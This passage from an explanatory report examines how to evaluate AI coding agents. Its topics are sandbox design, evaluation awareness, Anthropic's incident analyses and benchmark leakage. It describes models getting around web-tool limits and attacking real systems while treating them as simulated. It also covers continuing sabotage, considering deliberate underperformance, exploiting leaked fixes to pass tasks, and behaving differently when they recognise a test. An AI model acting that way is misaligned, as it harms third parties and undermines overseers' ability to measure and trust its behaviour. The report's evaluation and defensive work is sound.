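An approved list of sites would let the coding agent read current documentation, but the evaluator would also need to limit what the agent can do on those sites. The summer's incidents involved GitHub, where developers share code, and PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, and both would be obvious choices for the list. The evaluator should let the agent read and download from them but not post or upload. GitHub may also contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write, so the evaluator would have to block the project's own pages.

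The list also needs to be enforced outside the agent's control. Anthropic's October report describes how Claude got around limits on its web tool, which is a reason to enforce the rules on a separate machine that all of the sandbox's traffic has to pass through.

**Monitored live access** is the most realistic option and requires the most supervision. Anthropic tested various monitors against its past incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably, but new monitors that check the model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. A monitor should therefore examine the agent's commands and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Catching past incidents also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will recognize a new kind of misbehavior.

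If the company plans to let its coding agent read documentation and download packages, testing with saved copies of both would preserve most of the conditions that matter. Live internet access would be more informative if the agent will also deal with changing websites or outside users, but the company would need someone ready to stop the test.

### Clear limits and solvable tasks

Whichever option they choose, evaluators have to tell the agent what it may do. Anthropic recommends stating the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and phrasing the boundaries as instructions. For example, the prompt should tell the agent not to access the internet, even if the evaluator believes it can't. That instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the sandbox and leaves the connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and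 an agent that believes it may treat a real website as part of the exercise.

Some evidence suggests that clear limits help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident and added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. But the October incidents show that Claude can work around restrictions, so instructions can't replace technical barriers.

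These instructions don't have to make a test less realistic. The company would probably give its coding agent similar rules at work. A real attacker wouldn't give an agent such rules, but telling the agent to attack only the simulated target doesn't make that target any easier or harder to break into.

Evaluators also need to confirm that each task can be solved within the rules. Otherwise, the only way to succeed may be to break them, which would give the most reckless agent the highest score. The most direct check is to complete the task inside the finished sandbox, using only the tools and pages available to the agent. A task that was solvable with live internet access may become impossible after the evaluator closes the connection.

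Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that a monitor stops. Suppose the monitor stops 9 of 43 runs and the agent completes the task in 20 of the other 34. The success rate is 47 percent if the stopped runs count as failures and 59 percent if they are left out. The lower rate is more relevant to a company that would also stop the agent in deployment. Neither rate is a sound estimate of what the agent could do without the monitor, since some of the stopped runs might have succeeded. Evaluators should publish the number of stopped runs so that readers can calculate both rates.

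## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Many protections leave signs that a task isn't real work. An evaluator who seals a sandbox has to invent the company that the agent works for, and the company's accounts usually have little history. Tasks that a program can grade tend to read like puzzles. If a language model plays the users, their messages may sound machine-written. A coding agent might find an issue tracker with a single issue and a package installer that can't reach the internet. Any one of these could occur at a real company, but together they suggest a test.

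Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model can recognize a test without saying so, or say so and still behave as it otherwise would. Recognizing the test makes the score misleading only if it changes the model's behavior.

### How recognition biases a score

Suppose a model believes it is in a test during a share r of test runs and a share f of real sessions. It takes some harmful action at rate a when it has that belief and at rate b when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, the error in the test result is:

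measured rate − real rate = (r − f) × (a − b)

For example, if r is 80 percent, f is 10 percent, a is 1 percent and b is 5 percent, the model will act harmfully in 1.8 percent of test runs and 4.6 percent of runs in real use. If the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, a equals b and there is no error, however well it recognizes tests. There is also no error if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings.

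Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The test understates the danger in the first case and exaggerates it in the second.

Most published figures are about recognition (r and f). Its effect on behavior is harder to measure because researchers can't simply set a model's beliefs. They could compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a strange task might cause both the suspicion and the odd behavior.

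### Measuring recognition

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

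Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 12 newer models, with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The transcripts differ from those of 2025, so comparing the highest scores from the two experiments doesn't show how much models improved. But in the new experiment, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All three companies have released stronger models since.

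These scores depend partly on choices unrelated to recognition. Among real transcripts, the choice of model that produced them explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked about the motive behind tasks from a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance, but when asked where the transcripts came from, it identified a test more than 89 percent of the time. A model may therefore know that a task comes from a benchmark and still see it as a practical job.

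Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when someone asks is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly and that the question doesn't distort the ranking.

How often models say, unprompted, that they are being tested is a lower bound on how often they recognize it, and the rate varies greatly between tests. Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models said they were being tested less than 5 percent of the time in every condition.

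If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models said with their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers built a probe, a simple measurement of whether the activations look more like those for a test or for real use. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt began "You are talking to a real user:" and the other began "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

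At the best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign that the model recognized a test. The probe also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

The probe may have detected writing style rather than the model's recognition that it was being tested. The real prompts came from ordinary chats and the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark, so the probe could have separated casual writing from careful writing. A random probe did worse, but that doesn't rule out an effect of style.

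Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that different measures disagreed. It compares real coding sessions with three kinds of test. Sonnet 5 was best at recognizing invented scenarios in which another model simulated all users and tools. Probes couldn't tell scenarios built from real sessions apart from the sessions themselves, but Sonnet 5's own realism ratings could to some extent. The ratings couldn't tell invented scenarios run in a real sandbox apart from real sessions. Part of the disagreement comes from which real sessions were used for comparison, since the probes and the ratings ranked those sessions differently.

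### Looking for a change in behavior

The simplest check is to remove the runs in which a model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. The study of 15 models did this while comparing how models respond to cues in a user's message and to cues returned by a tool. Removing those runs shrank the difference by no more than 0.002 for any model. This suggests that stated recognition explains little of the difference, but the filter can't remove runs in which the model recognized the test without saying so.

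Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's activations directly. Heidari and colleagues added the direction measured by their probe to the activations of four models while the models generated text. Steering toward "test" raised the average score for saying that they recognized a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way had little visible effect because the models rarely mentioned tests even without steering.

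That experiment measured what the models said, but Li and colleagues cite experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, by Hua and colleagues, and by Anthropic in which steering or removing such directions changed safety-relevant behavior. The belief that it is being tested can therefore affect how a model behaves, at least for some models and tasks.

But steering may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues' prompts contrast a real user with an AI evaluator, so the steering direction may partly represent the difference between talking to a person and talking to a machine. Strong steering can also damage a model's general abilities, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. A change in safety behavior is more convincing evidence of the belief's effect if steering of the same strength in a random direction doesn't produce it.

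Researchers can also check transcripts for signs that the model recognized a test, and note how it behaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into written explanations, which can be wrong. In one long test, the model counseled a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. The explanations suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

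In other cases, the model appeared to think it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway. Recognizing a test therefore doesn't always improve the model's behavior. These examples can't show how often either pattern occurs, because Anthropic mostly examined an early version of the model, in transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the effects of evaluation awareness on behavior had so far been modest. UK AISI is more cautious about its own tests in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It ran four Claude models through 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company and found no spontaneous sabotage. But all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so UK AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they could tell they were being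 tested.

In a second experiment, the models had to continue from a history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0 percent for Opus 4.7. So three of the models sometimes misbehaved even though they could recognize such scenarios. But continuing someone else's sabotage may be a different tendency from starting one's own.

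### Anthropic's edited transcripts

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the real internet was simulated.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real. It showed each tool output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted new evidence this way in only about 1 percent of its actions.

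The researchers then repeatedly stopped a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence and let the model continue. Because everything before the edit stayed the same, this isolates the effect of the new evidence better than comparing two separate scenarios.

The researchers replayed Mythos 5 from two points, one where it was exploring the network and a later one where it was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package. They added details such as genuine or fake security certificates. At the later point, with evidence of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still acted outside the sandbox about 45 percent of the time, whether the evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. At the earlier point, it did so roughly 74 to 89 percent of the time.

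The table compares this result with other edits, including some to the transcripts of two other models.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the system was real | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as without the edit |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% |
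| Internal research model | A real company's details made to look fake | Backed off in 0%, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning started with a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100%, compared with 14% after a neutral opening |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a years-old business | Acted against the site in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
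| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted against the site in 23%, mostly by reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the user prohibiting access | Acted against the site in 0% |

The results differ because the models had different reasons for continuing. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that made little difference. It mostly believed it had permission, and edits about permission stopped it. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 replays per condition. With samples that small, the experiment could have missed a 15-point effect of the registration record in either direction.

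Anthropic also found that the models tended to continue what they had started. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the task's limits. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

This momentum complicates the experiment, since each replay began with a long history of the model's own actions. A model that started fresh with the same evidence might have been more careful. The edits may also have had unintended effects. A line stating that a host is real also reads as a warning, which a model might obey without changing its belief about whether it is in a simulation. In replays that lasted several turns, another Claude model invented the tool outputs, which may have differed from what the real tools would have returned.

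### Whether bad behavior in tests is only play-acting

In the edited transcripts, Mythos 5 acted just as often when its own reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real. This counts against the strong form of a common explanation for alarming test results, which is that the model knew the exercise was fake and would have behaved well if the stakes had been real.

These results don't show that Mythos 5 would knowingly harm real people. The model could write that a target might be real without believing it. When Anthropic asked after the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17 percent of its answers with the added evidence and 10 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos 5 may still have thought that a simulation was much more likely. It did abandon its original plan when the evidence was unambiguous.

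Anthropic found some weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, the tool that interprets activations picked up a signal that the environment was real, though Anthropic considers the evidence from activations inconclusive. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answer, 27 percent of the time instead of 13 percent.

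Simulated versions of the incident can't settle the question. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The models were right that it was a simulation, so play-acting and recklessness would look the same.

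Even if a model is only play-acting in a test, its behavior can still predict real harm. During the incidents, Mythos 5 and the internal research model treated the real internet as a simulation. The research model took one unusually fast response, in 0.155 seconds, as evidence of a simulation. When Anthropic replayed that model's deliberation, the model concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations. So f in the earlier formula can be high as well as r, and a model that is reckless whenever it suspects a simulation will then be reckless in real use too.

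### Can realism keep up?

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize, but they disagree about how far this will work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between clues in the environment and clues in the task. Evaluators can reduce clues in the environment with better tool responses and more natural user messages. But recognition that comes from the task "may be unavoidable". Many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model put in charge of such work has good reason to suspect a test.

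More encouragingly, Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 suggest that building scenarios from real sessions makes them more realistic, though Anthropic adds that some high-stakes situations have no real session to start from. In a later analysis, Anthropic expects auditing to become harder as models learn to recognize tests and take actions too sophisticated to simulate. The trend found by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned testing so often.

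The pessimists seem right that no test environment will fool every future model. But a test that a model can tell from real use can still be informative, as long as the clues don't change the behavior being measured. The task problem may also ease in some areas, since companies are giving models more high-stakes work and real examples will accumulate. For now, evaluators can measure how recognizable their evaluation is as a test and publish that figure with the result, as Li and colleagues recommend.

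A realistic environment also doesn't help if evaluators test the wrong situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that both lacked a permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Capability tests and behavior tests

It usually matters less if a model recognizes a capability test, which measures what it can do, than if it recognizes a test of its conduct. Developers train models to complete tasks whether or not the tasks are real, so a model that spots a coding benchmark will probably still try to fix the bug. It also can't pretend to have a skill it lacks, though it can easily behave well just for a test.

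Capability scores can still be wrong if a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) or uses its knowledge of the benchmark to cheat. A version of Sonnet 5 without the usual safety training once reasoned that a biology task was probably a benchmark and considered giving a superficial answer before deciding to try harder.

Anthropic checked 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 on dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging, 500 on biology and 300 on cybersecurity. A grader model scored none above 1 out of 10. If the grader would have caught every case, finding none in 800 suggests a true rate below about 0.4 percent on this mix of tests. But the grader read only the transcripts, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without revealing the intention in its reasoning.

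The company choosing a coding agent can therefore use a fairly artificial test to measure how many bugs the agent can fix, as long as the test includes the necessary tools. To learn whether the agent would delete data without asking or work around a permission check, the company should use a convincing copy of its own systems, with real project history and ordinary, incomplete requests. It should also include tasks that the agent can't finish within the rules, because impossible tasks contributed to the incidents.

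## Separating leaked answers from changed conditions in a score gap

Suppose a coding agent scores 78 percent on a public benchmark and 64 percent on a private test that a company built from its own bugs. The agent may have memorized some of the public answers, but the company's code may also be harder to work on, or its tools may suit the agent less well. Angulo and colleagues point out that skill and leakage can produce the same score. Similarly, leaked answers and changed conditions can produce the same gap between two scores.

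Leaked answers can inflate the public score even when there is no gap. If they added 10 points to the public score and the company's bugs were 10 points easier, the two scores would match. To measure each effect separately, an evaluator needs intermediate tests, each changing only one thing from the test before.

### Four scores and three steps

In this example, the evaluator runs two extra tests and gets these results.

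| Questions | Conditions | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Sandbox | 78% | |
| Private matched set | Sandbox | 70% | −8 |
| The company's own bugs | Sandbox | 58% | −12 |
| The same bugs | The company's tools | 64% | +6 |

A matched set has new questions written by the same procedure and to the same difficulty as an existing set, so the first step changes only whether the agent could have seen the questions before. The second step changes the kind of work, and the third gives the agent the tools it would have in deployment. The score changes from the three steps add up to the 14-point drop.

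If the company blamed the whole gap on leakage, it might look for a benchmark that is kept more secret, even though the largest drop comes from the move to the company's own code. It would also miss that the sandbox lowers the score on the company's own bugs by 6 points.

The evaluator has to keep everything else the same, including the model version, the harness, the grading and the number of steps the agent may take. Even then, the first drop could also occur without leaked answers if the developer tested many versions and released the one that scored highest partly by luck.

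A matched set can also miss some contamination. If the agent practiced on thousands of bugs in the benchmark's style, it will do well on both the public and the matched tasks. The advantage will disappear only at the second step, where the drop in score will look like an effect of the company's code. The same happens if the evaluator writes the matched tasks from old bug fixes that are on the web.

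### Checking that the sets are equally hard

The matched questions may be slightly harder than the public ones. The evaluator can check this with a control model that never saw the public questions, such as one trained before they were published. Suppose this model scores 45 percent on the public set and 42 percent on the matched set. Leakage can't explain that 3-point drop, so the evaluator attributes it to difficulty and lowers the leakage estimate from 8 points to 5.

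This correction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, but a stronger model may lose fewer. If the evaluator instead assumes that the odds of a correct answer fall by the same proportion for both models, the control's drop from 45 to 42 percent corresponds to a drop from 78 to about 76 percent for the agent. The estimate of leakage is then nearly 6 points.

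A suitable control model can be hard to find. For a coding benchmark, its training has to predate the original bug fixes as well as the benchmark, or it may have memorized the fixes from GitHub. Its score drop would then be partly due to leakage, and subtracting it would understate the agent's leakage. But a model old enough to predate the fixes may solve almost nothing, and a model that fails both sets can't show which is harder.

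### When the order of the steps matters

Adding up the steps also assumes that they don't affect one another. Suppose the evaluator also runs the public and matched questions with the company's tools, and the agent scores 86 percent on the public questions and 73 percent on the matched ones. The tools helped more on the public questions, perhaps because they include a web connection and some of the answers are online. The breakdown now depends on whether the evaluator changes the tools before or after switching from public to matched questions.

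| Step | Tools changed last | Tools changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Public to matched questions | −8 | −13 |
| Matched questions to the company's bugs | −12 | −9 |
| Sandbox to the company's tools | +6 | +8 |
| Total | −14 | −14 |

Both columns are correct. The first measures how much leakage inflated the public score, because the agent earned that score in a sandbox. The second would apply if the agent had earned the public score with web access. An evaluator with enough resources should run all six combinations of questions and tools, which requires two more runs but no new questions.

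### How many questions the comparison needs

The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two scores on separate sets of questions is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With 200 questions in each set, the 8-point drop from 78 to 70 percent has a margin of about 8.6 points. The true drop could be anything from zero to about 17 points, so this test wouldn't establish that any answers had leaked.

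Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,630 questions in each set. That many new questions would cost about $440,000 at $270 each, which is what questions for the science benchmark GPQA cost. Running the agent several times on each question would average out the variation between its runs, but it wouldn't remove the chance differences between the questions in each set.

The control model's 3-point drop is also an estimate, so it adds uncertainty. If the two models' results are independent, the corrected figure of 5 points has a margin of error of about 13 points with 200 questions per set. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 3,700 questions per set. In practice, models tend to miss the same questions, so some of the random error cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one drop from the other.

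The third step needs fewer questions because the agent attempts the same bugs twice. The margin depends on how many results change. If the tools let the agent fix 20 of the 200 bugs that it had failed to fix before, but make it fail 8 that it had fixed, the gain is 6 points with a margin of about 5. If 40 results improve and 28 get worse, the gain is still 6 points, but the margin grows to about 8.

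### What earlier matched sets found

Before language models, the best-known matched sets were for image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues made new versions of the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. As Talwar recounts in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (2026), models did noticeably worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

Some researchers attribute that drop to small differences between the old and new images rather than to years of tuning models to the old ones. If they are right, even a careful attempt to repeat a procedure can produce a harder test, and an evaluator without a control would mistake the extra difficulty for overfitting.

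Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked difficulty more directly. They made GSM1k, a private counterpart to the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. After an audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

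To test whether the new GSM1k problems resembled those in GSM8K, the researchers paid people to pick out one GSM1k problem shown with four from GSM8K. People chose correctly 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. The new problems therefore seem to be no harder, though with so few people the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two control models trained on data from before GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets, but they were probably too weak for this to reveal much.

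The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores around 80 percent, chance alone could explain a drop of up to 3 points, but not 8.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K, which is a sign of memorization. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger score drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorization seems to explain part of the overfitting, but much of the variation has other causes. For example, a developer could have trained on similar problems or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores.

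A model that scores lower on new questions may still have the skill being tested. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data. They think it is more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the answers. If so, a frontier model with no drop may still have trained on the test.

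In the same year, other researchers built a matched set for the TruthfulQA benchmark. They called it a retro-holdout because they made it after the original questions were public.

Fresh coding tasks, such as those in SWE-rebench, may differ in quality from older ones, so the two aren't automatically a matched set. Rewritten questions need checking too.

### SWE-bench Pro, where several things change at once

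SWE-bench Pro's public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, and its commercial tasks come from 18 private startup codebases. Models score lower on the commercial tasks, which differ from the public ones in both secrecy and type of code. The *SWE-Bench Pro* paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of working in company codebases. On its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, Scale AI presents the drop as evidence of how well models generalize to code they haven't seen. The scores are compatible with either explanation.

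The budget may also have changed. Scale allowed most models on its public leaderboard up to 250 turns with no cost limit, but it also ran some models on the public tasks with limits of 50 turns and $2.

| Model | Public, larger budget | Public, 50 turns and $2 | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
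| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Sonnet 4 scores 34 points lower in the last column than in the first, but it loses 25 of those points on the public tasks when the budget shrinks, so private code doesn't explain them. The last two columns are the fairer comparison, although they may not be fully comparable because the paper doesn't state a cost limit for the commercial runs. Scale also starts from public scores close to the limited-budget ones when it describes the drop in its *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement.

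Morph, which sells access to coding models, has a page titled *SWE-Bench Pro* that places public scores obtained with a larger budget next to the commercial scores, although it warns elsewhere on the page that the limits differ. It also advises buyers with private code to rely on the commercial scores. That is sensible if their code resembles a startup's, which may not be true of a fifteen-year-old billing system.

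With the smaller budget, GPT-5 drops 10 points and Opus 4.1 drops 5, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. These margins assume the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same codebase have a lot in common. On the public set, models solved fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in some codebases, and some models solved more than half in others. If success rates typically vary by 15 points from one codebase to another, a comparison of 11 codebases with 18 others has a margin of about 11 points, no matter how many tasks come from each. In that case, even GPT-5's drop could be due to which codebases Scale happened to include.

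The level of detail in the task descriptions can affect scores more than either secrecy or the type of code. GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent when it received only the problem statement, without the added requirements and interface details. Part of that drop is a scoring problem, because the tests expect particular names that the agent could no longer know. If the descriptions of the commercial tasks are slightly less complete, that could account for much of the gap.

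Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers flagged 249. The most common problems include tests that require details the task description never mentions and tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

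The audit covers only the public tasks. Suppose 30 percent of public tasks and 45 percent of commercial ones reject correct solutions. A model that solves 60 percent of sound tasks would score 42 percent on the public set and 33 percent on the commercial set, a 9-point gap with no leakage and no difference in the code.

The audit also gives a hint of leakage. The best public score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of 70 percent, so the leading model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. But a model that meets an unstated requirement may have remembered the original fix or found it during the test.

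Morph describes a report, filed in March 2026, that the task environments contained each project's full history, including the later fix. The person who filed it found that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks when using the mini-swe-agent harness. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said whether it used the corrected version for its leaderboard, where the top five entries used that harness. The commercial environments may have had the same flaw, which could have inflated scores there too.

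Scale already has most of what it needs to separate these effects. It holds back 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, built to mirror the public set, to check whether models have overfitted. If it ran the same models on the public, held-out and commercial sets with the same harness and budget, the gap between public and held-out scores would mainly reflect leaked tasks, and the gap between held-out and commercial scores would mainly reflect the type of code. With sets this large, the first gap would have a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, before allowing for differences between projects. Scale does not publish held-out results on its leaderboards.

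The second step would still include some leakage, because the held-out tasks come from public code. Scale chose projects with licenses that discourage companies from using the code commercially, but a license doesn't guarantee that the code stays out of training data.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would show how much of a gap comes from faulty tasks, as long as the people choosing the subset don't remove tasks because a favored model failed them.

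### Whether rankings survive

Two models swap ranks only if the difference between their drops is larger than the difference between their public scores. On GSM1k, drops ranged from about zero to 8 points, so a model that led by 10 points on GSM8K would almost certainly still lead on the new problems, but a 3-point lead could easily disappear.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* concludes that success rates on different families of coding benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, but that the relative order of models is still a useful guide.

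SWE-bench Pro only partly supports this. In Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard from September 2026, 11 models also have a public score. Of the 55 pairs of these models, 43 are in the same order on both sets. Private code isn't necessarily the reason the other 12 differ, since the budgets and harnesses also differ.

Four models used mini-swe-agent on both sets, which makes them easier to compare.

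| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads on both, but the other three are in reverse order. GPT-5.4 goes from 7 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to nearly 4 points behind, a swing of 11 points with a margin of error of about 10. This is the largest swing among six pairs, so it could still be due to chance. A company choosing one of these models for private code has some reason to prefer Muse Spark 1.1, but little basis for ranking the other three.

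### When a leaked test can still be trusted

Talwar asks what an evaluator can learn from a model's answers alone if the developer may have trained on every test question. He proves that an accurate estimate is possible only if a small number of inputs make up most of what users will ask, a distribution he calls "amenable".

Suppose two models answer every test question correctly, but one is also right about everything else and the other is wrong about everything else. If the test questions make up 10 percent of what users ask, the first model's true accuracy is 100 percent and the second's is 10 percent. Their test answers are identical, so no analysis of those answers can show an evaluator which model produced them. The safest guess is an accuracy of 55 percent, which could be off by 45 points.

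If the test questions make up 99 percent of what users ask, the same uncertainty shrinks to 1 point. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot. Many riders will ask how much a monthly pass costs, and the model has probably seen that question many times in training. Removing it from the test for that reason would be a mistake, because the memorized answer is useful to riders if it is still correct. In the worked example, by contrast, the company should discount the points due to leakage, because its future bugs will be new.

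Talwar measures amenability by the share of requests outside the t most common inputs. The faster this share falls as t grows, the easier the evaluation. He cites an analysis in which 1,000 words made up nearly three quarters of all the words in a large set of Reddit posts, and 10,000 made up about 93 percent. A moderate number of words could therefore be enough to test a program that reads English aloud. He also cites a finding that more than 30 percent of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 kinds of task. This is weaker support, since two prompts for the same kind of task can have different answers.

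Even when users often repeat the same inputs, a test that may have leaked needs far more samples than a fresh one. With fresh questions, the number of samples needed for an error of α grows in proportion to 1/α². With possibly leaked questions and k common inputs, it grows roughly in proportion to k/α², so 100 common inputs require on the order of 100 times as many samples. The evaluator needs the extra samples to learn how common each input is, because a model could be wrong on exactly the inputs that a sample underrepresents.

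An evaluator who can ask the model new questions may do better, sometimes without knowing the answers to them. Talwar uses self-correctors, a technique from software testing that checks one answer against others. For example, to test whether a model can multiply 37 by 48, an evaluator could pick a random number, say 15, ask for 37 × 63 and 37 × 15, and subtract the second answer from the first, which should give 37 × 48. A model that had only memorized the original product would probably get the new ones wrong. Talwar proves that this works for certain mathematical functions, but bug fixes have no comparable rule that connects one answer to another.

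The impossibility result assumes the worst possible developer, as Talwar acknowledges. Real models usually carry over some skill to new questions, as the GSM1k results show, so a score on leaked questions is still evidence, though not a guarantee. The theory also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real requests, and it doesn't address whether the test measures the right thing. It therefore applies to the first step of the worked example, from public to matched questions, but can't explain the drop on the company's own code.

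Talwar distinguishes benchmarking, which compares models, from evaluation, which estimates how well one model will do on a particular job. A modest number of fresh questions from the job is enough for evaluation. The agent fixed 64 percent of the company's 200 bugs using the company's own tools. That estimates its success rate to within about 7 points and doesn't depend on the public benchmark. It is still a test score, and developers might reject some of the fixes that passed. The company would need the full breakdown of the gap only to decide how far to trust the public score. It couldn't apply the same correction to another vendor's agent, which may have seen more or fewer of the answers.

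## Comparing protected test scores with results in use

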